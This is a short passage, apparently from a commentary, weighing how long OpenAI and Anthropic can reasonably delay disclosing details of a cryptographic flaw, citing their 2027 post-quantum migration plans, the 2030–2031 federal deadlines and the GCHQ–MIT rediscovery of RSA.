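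OpenAI and Anthropic's statement of 5 December set no date for releasing the details. The companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and waiting at least that long seems reasonable if the attack could become practical. Waiting for the federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031 would keep the flaw secret for several years. GCHQ had the RSA method to itself for less than four years before researchers at MIT found it independently. By 2030 a foreign laboratory might well have found the flaw, while operators who doubted an unexplained warning were still using the old systems.
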